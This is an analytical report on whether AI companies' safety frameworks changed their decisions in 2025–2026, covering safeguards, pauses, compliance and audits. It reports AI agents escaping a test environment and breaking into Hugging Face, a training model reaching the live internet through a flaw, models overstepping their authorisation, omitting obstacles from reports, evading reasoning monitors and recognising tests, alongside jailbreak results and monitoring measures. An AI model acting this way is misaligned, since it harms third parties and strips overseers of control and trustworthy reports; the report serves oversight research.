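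Differences within a single model fit this explanation. UK AISI often found safeguards against biological misuse, for which companies had activated their strongest protections, much harder to defeat than the same model's safeguards against other kinds of misuse. Differences between companies or models can't explain that gap, but other factors might. Dangerous biology has fewer harmless uses than, say, computer security, so a company can block more of it without annoying customers. Governments and biosecurity experts had also been pressing companies about biological weapons.

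Comparing companies is even harder. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. It does not name the systems, so outsiders cannot check which ones had safeguards triggered by a framework. Even if it did, the effect of frameworks would be hard to isolate, because companies whose frameworks have triggered safeguards also tend to have the most capable models and large budgets. Some companies work with UK AISI to find and fix weaknesses, which would improve their results with or without a framework. The 40-fold increase in effort is also hard to attribute to frameworks, since the two systems may come from different companies.

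Anthropic's 2025 releases made a cleaner test possible. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out on the same day, but only Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections. If the same experts had attacked both models with the same biology questions, the difference in the hours they needed to succeed would have been a good estimate of how much the extra protections added. Anthropic's safeguards report does not include this comparison.

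That experiment would still not show whether Anthropic would have built the classifiers without its policy. The timing supports Anthropic's claim that the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections after an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed some improvement on tests related to biological weapons, and it applied them to Opus 4 before establishing that they were required. However, competitors, customers and regulators could have given it similar reasons to improve the classifiers.

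### Harm outside the chosen risks

A safeguard can work as intended without preventing serious misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them.

Anthropic's framework did not require ASL-3 protections against cyber operations, which it listed as a capability to investigate, without a formal threshold. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic said the new deployment measures were not intended to address problems unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework did require basic protections for all models, including a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, and automated detection of abuse.

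Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts, but only after the attackers had made progress, so its monitoring worked partly. The case is poor evidence about the strength of ASL-3 but better evidence about its coverage, because a framework's strongest safeguards protect only against the dangers the company has chosen to cover. Anthropic's 2026 thresholds still do not include cyberattacks.

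### Displacement and the open-weight lag

Attackers can switch immediately to an equally capable model if it has weaker safeguards. This is a practical concern because UK AISI found that basic jailbreaks work on some recent systems. Improving the best-defended model would not prevent attackers from switching.

Open-weight models create a more lasting problem. Users can cheaply remove even their trained refusals, and the developer cannot fix copies people have already downloaded. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about four months. UK AISI had earlier given a range of four to eight months, with the lower figure based on a general capability index and the higher one, an upper bound, based on METR's time horizons.

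If the same lag applies to dangerous abilities, a safeguard on a closed model may mainly delay free access to them. Suppose a new ability creates a 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster once people can use it freely. Without safeguards, the risk over three years would be about 3 per cent. A perfect safeguard on every closed model would delay free access by four months and reduce that risk to about 2.7 per cent, a cut of only 11 per cent.

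UK AISI argues that such a delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", can still be valuable because defenders can use the same ability first and governments can prepare. If they used the four months to halve the later risk, the total in the example would fall to about 1.3 per cent. The safeguard's benefit would include only preparations that people would not have completed in time without it.

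The general lag between open and closed models may also be a poor guide to the lag in a specific dangerous capability. Developers of open models may focus on popular benchmarks, and their models may do worse on the long tasks that matter most for a complex attack. For cyberattacks, however, the measured lag is similar. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either developer, Z.ai or DeepSeek.

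No comparable public estimate for biological weapons appears to exist, and the lag there could be longer if developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI found that leaving it out worked well for open-weight models of proteins and largely preserved their other abilities, but further training might undo the effect. The value of a delay also depends on how quickly defenders can act. Software companies can fix many weaknesses within four months, whereas developing and distributing a new vaccine would usually take longer.

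## Whether frameworks change decisions that cost the company something

A safeguard protects nobody if the company decides it would lose too much by applying it. In the earlier example, the probability that a company acts on its test results was 90 per cent. Decisions in which a company stands to lose something are too rare for anyone to estimate the real figure, but Anthropic and OpenAI made several publicly in 2026. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. OpenAI released a model that it had rated Critical, stopped training after its agents attacked another company, and held back a new model.

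### Testing rival explanations

Process tracing is a method, used mainly in political science, for finding out what caused a single event. The researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each one should have left, and looks for that evidence. For a company's decision, the researcher asks what the framework required, what the company did, what reason it gave, and what else could explain the decision.

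The order of events can rule out an explanation for a company's decision. If a company stopped training a week before its tests found a dangerous ability, the test result did not cause the stop. But if a pause followed both a test result and an accident, either could have caused it. Better evidence is a decision that would be unlikely if the framework had played no part, such as a new rule that applies only to models above a threshold.

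Evidence changes the odds between two explanations according to how much better one predicts it:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if the framework was the cause) ÷ P(evidence if something else was)

Suppose a researcher thinks a framework and fear of bad publicity are equally likely to have caused a company's decision. The company then credits its framework. It would do that 90 per cent of the time if the framework was the cause, but perhaps 75 per cent of the time if fear of publicity was, because crediting the framework looks good. The odds in favour of the framework rise only to 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55 per cent. Suppose the evidence was instead that the company applied a rule only above the framework's threshold, and that this was 60 per cent likely if the framework was the cause and 10 per cent likely if fear of publicity was. The odds would then be 6 to 1, or 86 per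 cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company's own praise for its framework is weak evidence. An admission that embarrasses the company is usually stronger evidence.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

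Anthropic argued that one developer stopping achieves little while others carry on, and that the old rule had given its staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In the earlier text, the company had specifically warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that people had easily come to see the policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

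The LessWrong critic who remembered employees calling the policy binding gave more detail in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had complained to Anthropic staff that the company was breaking what he took to be a promise not to push AI capabilities forward. In almost every conversation, they replied that any such promise had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. If his account is accurate, staff used the policy to answer criticism about advancing capabilities, and the company benefited from a promise it later withdrew.

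Another critic, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic would now go ahead whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still thought it better for a company to change its promise openly than to break it quietly later or rewrite it just before a release.

There are at least two possible explanations for the change. The promise may never have had much force, so Anthropic lost nothing by dropping it, or keeping it may have been about to become a burden. Anthropic's admission about its staff supports the second explanation, because a rule that nobody took seriously would not have discouraged anyone from declaring that a threshold had been reached. The old policy therefore probably affected decisions, though partly by making people reluctant to recognise danger. Anthropic does not appear to have ever paused training under the policy, and it changed the promise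 when keeping it came to look too burdensome.

### When one company's safeguards depend on another's

Like Anthropic's, some other companies' commitments depend on what their competitors do. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 test, whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, has a similar effect, because a model doesn't meet that description if a competitor's model offers the same help.

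OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a more detailed clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

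A sensible argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one model may inconvenience its customers without stopping attackers, who can switch to an equally capable model if it is unguarded. But attackers don't always find the weakest model, and the clauses can also make it harder to get out of a bad situation. The table shows an invented case with three equally capable models. Each of the first three numbers in a row is the yearly risk of disaster if attackers used only the corresponding company's model.

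| Situation | Company A | Company B | Company C | Risk if attackers always find the weakest model | Risk if each attacker picks one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are careful | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C drops its safeguards | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.23% |
| A and B loosen theirs in response | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.43% |
| C becomes careful again, alone | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

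If attackers always find the weakest model, A and B do no immediate harm by loosening their safeguards. If attackers choose at random, A and B nearly double the risk, although both can truthfully claim to be safer than C. In either case, C now has less reason to improve. If A and B had kept their safeguards, C could have brought the risk back down to 0.1 per cent by improving its own. Now the same improvement reduces the risk only to 0.4 per cent if attackers find the weakest model, or 0.3 per cent if they choose at random. If C's framework also makes its safeguards depend on its competitors', all three companies can wait for one another indefinitely.

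OpenAI's clause partly avoids this problem because it requires OpenAI to tighten its safeguards again once C overtakes it. A clause that only makes a company's commitments depend on what others do doesn't include that requirement.

Companies could solve the problem by tightening their safeguards together, and OpenAI has since proposed something similar. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. Developers would agree on capability limits and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit. OpenAI argues that common standards would let careful companies continue without a competitive disadvantage.

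The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Its preferred measure of capability combines perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A company would need a better measure to check whether a competitor had kept to a shared limit.

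### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework was strictest about Critical models. For cyberattacks, it required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also required additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecast would reach that level.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) the Critical rating that it had been unable to rule out for Astra on 7 August. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In expert-led tests, it also broke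 out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and the rollout began two days later. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially restricted advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. The other restrictions on access were brief, as the model was due to reach all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

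Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the rule took effect. On a strict reading, it took effect when OpenAI formally rated the model Critical. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient that same day, so it never had to halt. On a cautious reading, the rule applied from 7 August. Over the next 25 days, OpenAI continued some Astra training and testing but kept many other workloads paused until they met new security requirements. The rule requires the company to specify safeguards, not to finish building them, so this work was allowed if OpenAI had already specified those requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, says the company had "defined and started implementing" stronger safeguards over the preceding weeks. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had defined them before each piece of work resumed.

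OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, though it did not promise to. On 18 August, the company was still planning the revision, and it does not appear to have published one before releasing Astra. OpenAI decided what a Critical model needed while it was preparing to sell one, and without a published revision, nobody outside the company could compare Astra's safeguards with a standard written in advance.

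There is nevertheless good evidence that the rating mattered. After the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations involving tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. When it decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools. Fear of another accident could explain monitoring in general, but it doesn't easily explain why the stricter rule began then and applied to Astra. The monitoring was also expensive, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

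The limits on Astra's security functions are harder to attribute to OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had restricted cyber misuse since February, when it released its first High model, so the July attack cannot explain the whole practice. But after its agents broke into another firm that month, OpenAI had obvious reasons to be careful with a model more capable of such attacks, whatever its framework required.

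Later releases made the Critical rating look less exceptional. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a product for security work, on 5 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models it released on 17 November were Critical for cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first release rated High for AI self-improvement. Within 11 weeks of the first Critical release, a level that OpenAI had associated with halting development had become a normal rating for its new models. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work, and OpenAI's rule always allowed development to continue once it had specified them. But it suggests that the rule leads to extra protections and some delay, and is unlikely to stop a model for long.

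### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had tested the agents without the safeguards it used for customers at the time, and it concluded from later tests that those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

The framework partly explains this gap. It applied to models OpenAI planned to release, major agents it used internally, and significant changes in how people could use existing models. A model rated High for cyberattacks needed security controls during development and protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI could choose to assess a model partway through development if it foresaw a severe risk. The framework required full safeguards throughout development only for models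 rated Critical.

An evaluation did not fit neatly into any of these categories. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, where the company trains and tests models, from internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work. By that distinction, the July agents were in research, which had the fewest requirements under the 2025 framework.

Fifteen months before the attack, OpenAI noted in its framework that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. But the framework's elicitation rules called for testing models that almost never refused and giving them the best available tools, which can make a capability evaluation one of the riskiest things a company does with a model. The framework gave much less guidance on containing these tests than on interpreting their scores.

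OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Before July, it concentrated on internal use of its leading models and on its most important training runs, and did not cover every test in which a model used tools. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI built the expanded system knowing what had happened, so a new kind of attack would be a fairer test.

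OpenAI also built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets nearby. Astra never went after these targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56 per cent of runs according to *Path to Astra*, and in 48 per cent according to the launch announcement two days later. The two posts' descriptions differ slightly, which may explain the gap, but OpenAI did not reconcile the figures in either post. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra attacked software suppliers more often than Sol did, which is a reason not to rely on one favourable test.

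### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and some smaller experiments for longer.

OpenAI gave slightly different reasons for the slowdown at different times. On 18 August, it cited both the attack and the early evidence about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described the two-week pause as following the attack and did not mention the rating as a cause.

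The attack better explains the first measures. OpenAI stopped work in its research systems straight away, before the announcement about Astra. The two-week pause also covered its latest models generally, whereas the framework's rule for Critical models would have justified stopping only Astra. Either the attack or the framework could explain the longer hold on the largest run, because that run was for future versions of Astra.

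The effect of accidents is clearer in a second incident, after which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which relays OpenAI's account. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach the live internet, where it gained access to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) stated on 17 November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training, so some work may have stayed on hold for longer than 11 days.

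A containment failure triggered this second stop. OpenAI had not announced a newly crossed threshold, and it stopped more of its work than it had in response to Astra's rating alone. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other developers were applying comparable standards. It has an interest in making its sacrifice look large, but 11 days without training or testing its best models would be costly for any company in this market.

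Anthropic reported similar incidents. Bloomberg writes that test versions of both companies' technology had accessed outside platforms, and that both companies then said it would make sense to pace development. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch, whose report InfoCom relays, that the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

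If that is true, an incident can't explain the delay, and neither can the old promise to pause, which Anthropic had dropped months earlier. The new policy may still have played a part, or Anthropic's leaders may have wanted to set an example while they asked for a slower pace across the industry. The company would also have had a reason to play down the role of incidents shortly before its stock market debut, which Bloomberg expected within days of 17 November. The public evidence is too thin to choose between these explanations. The delay does show that a company can accept a costly pause when no rule forces it to.

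### What OpenAI rewrote

OpenAI promised in August to extend its framework across training and deployment. It has since published several new rules, but mostly in other documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

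By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It trained frontier models without live internet access and regularly had its strongest models try to escape. It had also built a system, Control Room, that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It had revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, on 29 October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revision made faithfulness to human intentions the document's foundation, and OpenAI admitted that its current models did not yet fully meet it.

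These changes address what went wrong in July more directly than another capability threshold would. They also leave OpenAI a good deal of freedom. The November post says the company's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so the group need not see all of them. Because OpenAI adopted the rules after the attack, they are better evidence that it changed its rules in response to an incident than that it had been restrained by them.

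ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth before safety. The lawsuit came after the pauses in the summer and September, so it cannot have caused them, though OpenAI may well have expected legal trouble as soon as its agents broke into another company's systems. Government pressure is easier to identify in OpenAI's agreement to admit outside evaluators, which the company linked to its commitments under a White House accord.

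### The model OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had released earlier that month. The company said the update was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

The framework partly supported this decision but did not clearly require it. For a model at High or Critical, staff had to report on safeguards against misalignment. They could argue, for example, that the model consistently follows instructions, including vague ones, and that the instructions rule out severe harm. That argument is weaker if the model exceeds its authority. But the framework set no minimum score for staying within scope, and OpenAI could have relied on other protections, such as monitoring. The framework listed a model's tendency to undermine safeguards as a subject for research, with no threshold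 of its own.

Commercial reasons could also explain the decision. Customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised or misleads them about its work. OpenAI had also just dealt with the escape of 20 September, and releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been hard to defend. In November, the company cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards. But the fault made the model a worse product as well as a less safe one, so OpenAI did not have to choose between safety and product quality.

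The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months later. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good scores may be less reliable.

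OpenAI had therefore withheld one model partly because of how the model reported its work, then released another that was worse than the existing model in a closely related way. These decisions could be consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, or much better at staying within scope, and OpenAI had strengthened its other safeguards in the meantime. Outsiders could have checked if OpenAI had published a minimum acceptable result. Without one, they know that OpenAI was willing to delay a model, but not how bad a result would have delayed the next one.

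### Frameworks, incidents and reputation

The table compares the costly precautions by how clearly a framework called for them and what preceded them.

| Precaution | Did the framework call for it? | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitors everything Astra does with tools | Yes, as a safeguard during development | Test results on Astra, and the July attack |
| OpenAI limits Astra's security functions at release | Yes, in general terms | The Critical rating, and the July attack |
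| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Not for all the models affected | The July attack |
| OpenAI holds its largest training run until 28 August | Partly | The July attack and the results on Astra |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its best models for 11 days | Not clearly | The escape of 20 September |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Only in general terms | Poor alignment results, and the escape of 20 September |
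| Anthropic delays initial training by six weeks | Unclear | Incidents, which Anthropic says were not the reason |

The framework's influence is clearest in the first row, where OpenAI's rating of one model led to a specific, fairly expensive measure. Incidents explain the broadest stops better than the framework does. Reputation and the threat of legal action probably contributed to most of these decisions, but outsiders have little evidence for distinguishing these motives from sincere concern about safety.

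In 2025, Anthropic applied its third-level protections to Claude Opus 4 even though no known accident had forced it to. Those protections cost money and inconvenienced some customers, but the company could still release the model. This and the extra monitoring of Astra suggest that frameworks can get companies to pay for safeguards that let them continue. The evidence that a framework can make a company stop is much weaker. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, and OpenAI's broadest stops followed failures that its framework had not prevented.

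Public cases may give a distorted picture. If a framework leads staff to fix a problem early, there may be no dramatic decision to report, and outsiders may not hear about it when managers quietly overrule a framework. Nearly all the evidence on motives comes from the companies themselves. Dated internal records could change these judgements considerably, especially for the two-week pause, because they could show whether staff were discussing Astra's test results before they decided to stop.

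## Whether companies do what their frameworks say, and who can check

Outsiders know about the pauses and delays of 2026 mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic announced them. Only staff can see most of what a framework requires, such as running a test on time or switching on a monitor. Evidence on compliance therefore comes from the few promises that outsiders can check directly, and from what the company chooses or is required to disclose.

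### Promises that companies broke, or may have broken

Anthropic has given the frankest account of its own lapses. When it introduced the second version of its policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had not met every requirement of the first. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without standard techniques that might have slightly improved the models' performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but leaving out those techniques was more serious.

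xAI's record is worse. In its draft framework of February 2025, the company promised a revised version within three months, and it took six. In July, before the revision was ready, it released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, or model card. The card followed about six weeks later. Grok 4 had also exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, but this broke no commitment, because xAI never adopted them.

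The missing card does not prove that nobody tested the model. In a survey used for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said it had commissioned outside safety tests that were completed before broad internal deployment. It did not name the testers, so outsiders could not ask them to confirm this.

Google and OpenAI also released models in 2025 without the expected documents. Both had promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new releases. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. Some people argue that the promise set no deadline, which would excuse Google's delay but not OpenAI's omission. OpenAI defended the omission by saying that GPT-4.1 was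 not a frontier model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the Gemini release, but Google said it had kept them.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments when the deadline passed in February 2025. Ten had not publicly met all of the commitments. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. These grades largely reflect whether a company had published an adequate policy, so they are poor evidence of what it did afterwards.

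A year later, the same group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and with it California's law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that the model's High rating for cyberattacks required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require these safeguards only for High models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dispute. Full access to OpenAI's records might not have settled it, because the two sides mainly disagreed about what the rule meant.

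Most of these cases concern publication, since anyone can notice a missing document, while a skipped test is much harder to detect. This makes the list unusable for estimating how often companies break their frameworks.

### Scores for the White House commitments

The broadest measurement of compliance covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. These included outside testing, protecting model weights and reporting what their models can do. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

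OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Most of the eleven had probably just not published anything that earned a point, since it is hard to believe that a company would do nothing to protect one of its most valuable assets.

The findings largely agree with earlier reviews by journalists. On the first anniversary of the commitments, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signatories, and six described what they had done. That review found less evidence of progress on sharing information and on public and third-party reporting. But both the journalists and the researchers relied on what companies said about themselves, so the scores measure what companies disclose more directly than what they do. The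 scores also concern promises made before nearly all of the frameworks existed.

### What happens after an outsider reports a danger

Outside evaluators regularly publish dangers they have found in models, and a company that wants to keep risk low should respond to the serious ones. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies do so. They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then narrowed down the findings in steps.

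| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set beforehand | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

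The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. By that standard, companies did not respond to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86 per cent). Governments did not do much better. The researchers could document some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

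The headline figure is easy to misread because a company can fix a fault without saying so, perhaps to avoid helping attackers or giving material to lawyers. It can also announce a fix without saying who found the problem, especially if its own staff had found it too. The Belfer Center study therefore claims only that there is little public evidence of companies responding consistently in a way outsiders can attribute and verify.

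The table below shows how much the true response rate depends on fixes that nobody outside can see.

| Share of the 154 that companies dealt with quietly | Share of all 179 that they dealt with |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| A quarter | 35% |
| Half | 57% |
| Three quarters | 78% |

Companies would have dealt with most of the significant findings if they had quietly fixed 65 of the 154 (42 per cent), and nothing in the public record rules that out.

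There are other reasons to be cautious about the study's counts. Several reports may describe the same weakness, so one unannounced fix could account for several missing responses. Evaluators published the latest findings only about three months before the study, which may be too little time for a company to change a model and write about it. Casper has also co-written papers calling for outsiders to have more access to companies, which is a reason to look closely at how his team classified the findings but doesn't make the counts wrong.

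The figure could also overstate how well the companies did. It counts a publicly announced mitigation even if the mitigation does not work, and outsiders cannot always check whether it does, as with OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5. It also excludes anonymous results, including UK AISI's comparisons of unnamed systems, because a finding must concern an identifiable model.

Evaluators could resolve much of this uncertainty by repeating the original tests on current models. This would show whether a fault was still there, but not whether a company that fixed it did so because of the report. Until someone does this on a large scale, the study is good evidence that companies rarely explain what they do with outsiders' findings, but weak evidence that they ignore the findings.

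### What an audit could establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices. This requires access to confidential information, which would let auditors check more than what companies publish. How much they could establish would still depend on the question.

Some parts of Anthropic's 2025 rule on repeating its tests after six months of improvements are easier to check than others. An auditor could easily check from dated records whether the tests took place. It would take specialists to find out whether staff had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and they might have to rerun some of the tests. Good specialists could disagree about whether the staff were right to place the model below the threshold, because that is a matter of judgement.

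In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic limited outside review to the easiest of these questions. It promised to commission a review about once a year that would focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on time and that the right people approved its release, without considering whether the tests were any good.

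It is reasonable to start with procedural reviews because they are cheap, they need no expertise in weapons, and their results are hard to dispute. One would have caught the late evaluations that Anthropic reported in 2024. But a company can follow a procedure perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires external review of its risk reports for some capabilities, so outsiders can challenge the company's reasoning as well as check whether it followed its procedures.

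A clean audit is also weaker evidence of compliance if the auditor can check only a sample. Suppose a company's framework requires it to monitor every training run and test in which a model uses tools, and staff forget to do so for 5 per cent of them. An auditor who checks 20 at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that nobody monitored (1 − 0.95²⁰), and one who checks 60 has a 95 per cent chance. If staff miss only 1 in 1,000, the chance with 60 checks falls to about 6 per cent, yet a single unmonitored test can be enough for an accident like the attack on Hugging Face.

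Random checks also assume that a company behaves the same way whether or not it is being watched. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs an institute for AI auditing, wants auditors to examine whole companies instead of individual models. He proposes graded levels of assurance, from basic transparency up to verification strong enough to support a treaty. The higher levels would be worth more but would require companies to give up far more control over what outsiders see.

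### Who pays, and who decides what evaluators see

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that developers currently hold the data, logs and models needed for evaluation, so they can mostly decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns.

Companies do most of the testing reported in the system cards they publish with new models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Companies ran 68 per cent internally, and outsiders ran the rest, a little over two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive funding from developers they help to assess. Much of the remaining money comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

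Google DeepMind pays its external evaluators for their time. Payment doesn't prove that an evaluator is biased, and somebody has to fund the work. According to the Future of Life Institute, the evaluators give the company their analyses and raw data, and the company's own experts then rate the severity of the results and write the reports. A company that does this can soften an unwelcome finding without pressuring the evaluator who made it.

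An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still depends on that developer for future access, unless the model's weights are public. The evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* include several on OpenAI and Anthropic models, produced in partnership with the developers. METR could produce the report on DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement because those developers publish their models' weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that even invited evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

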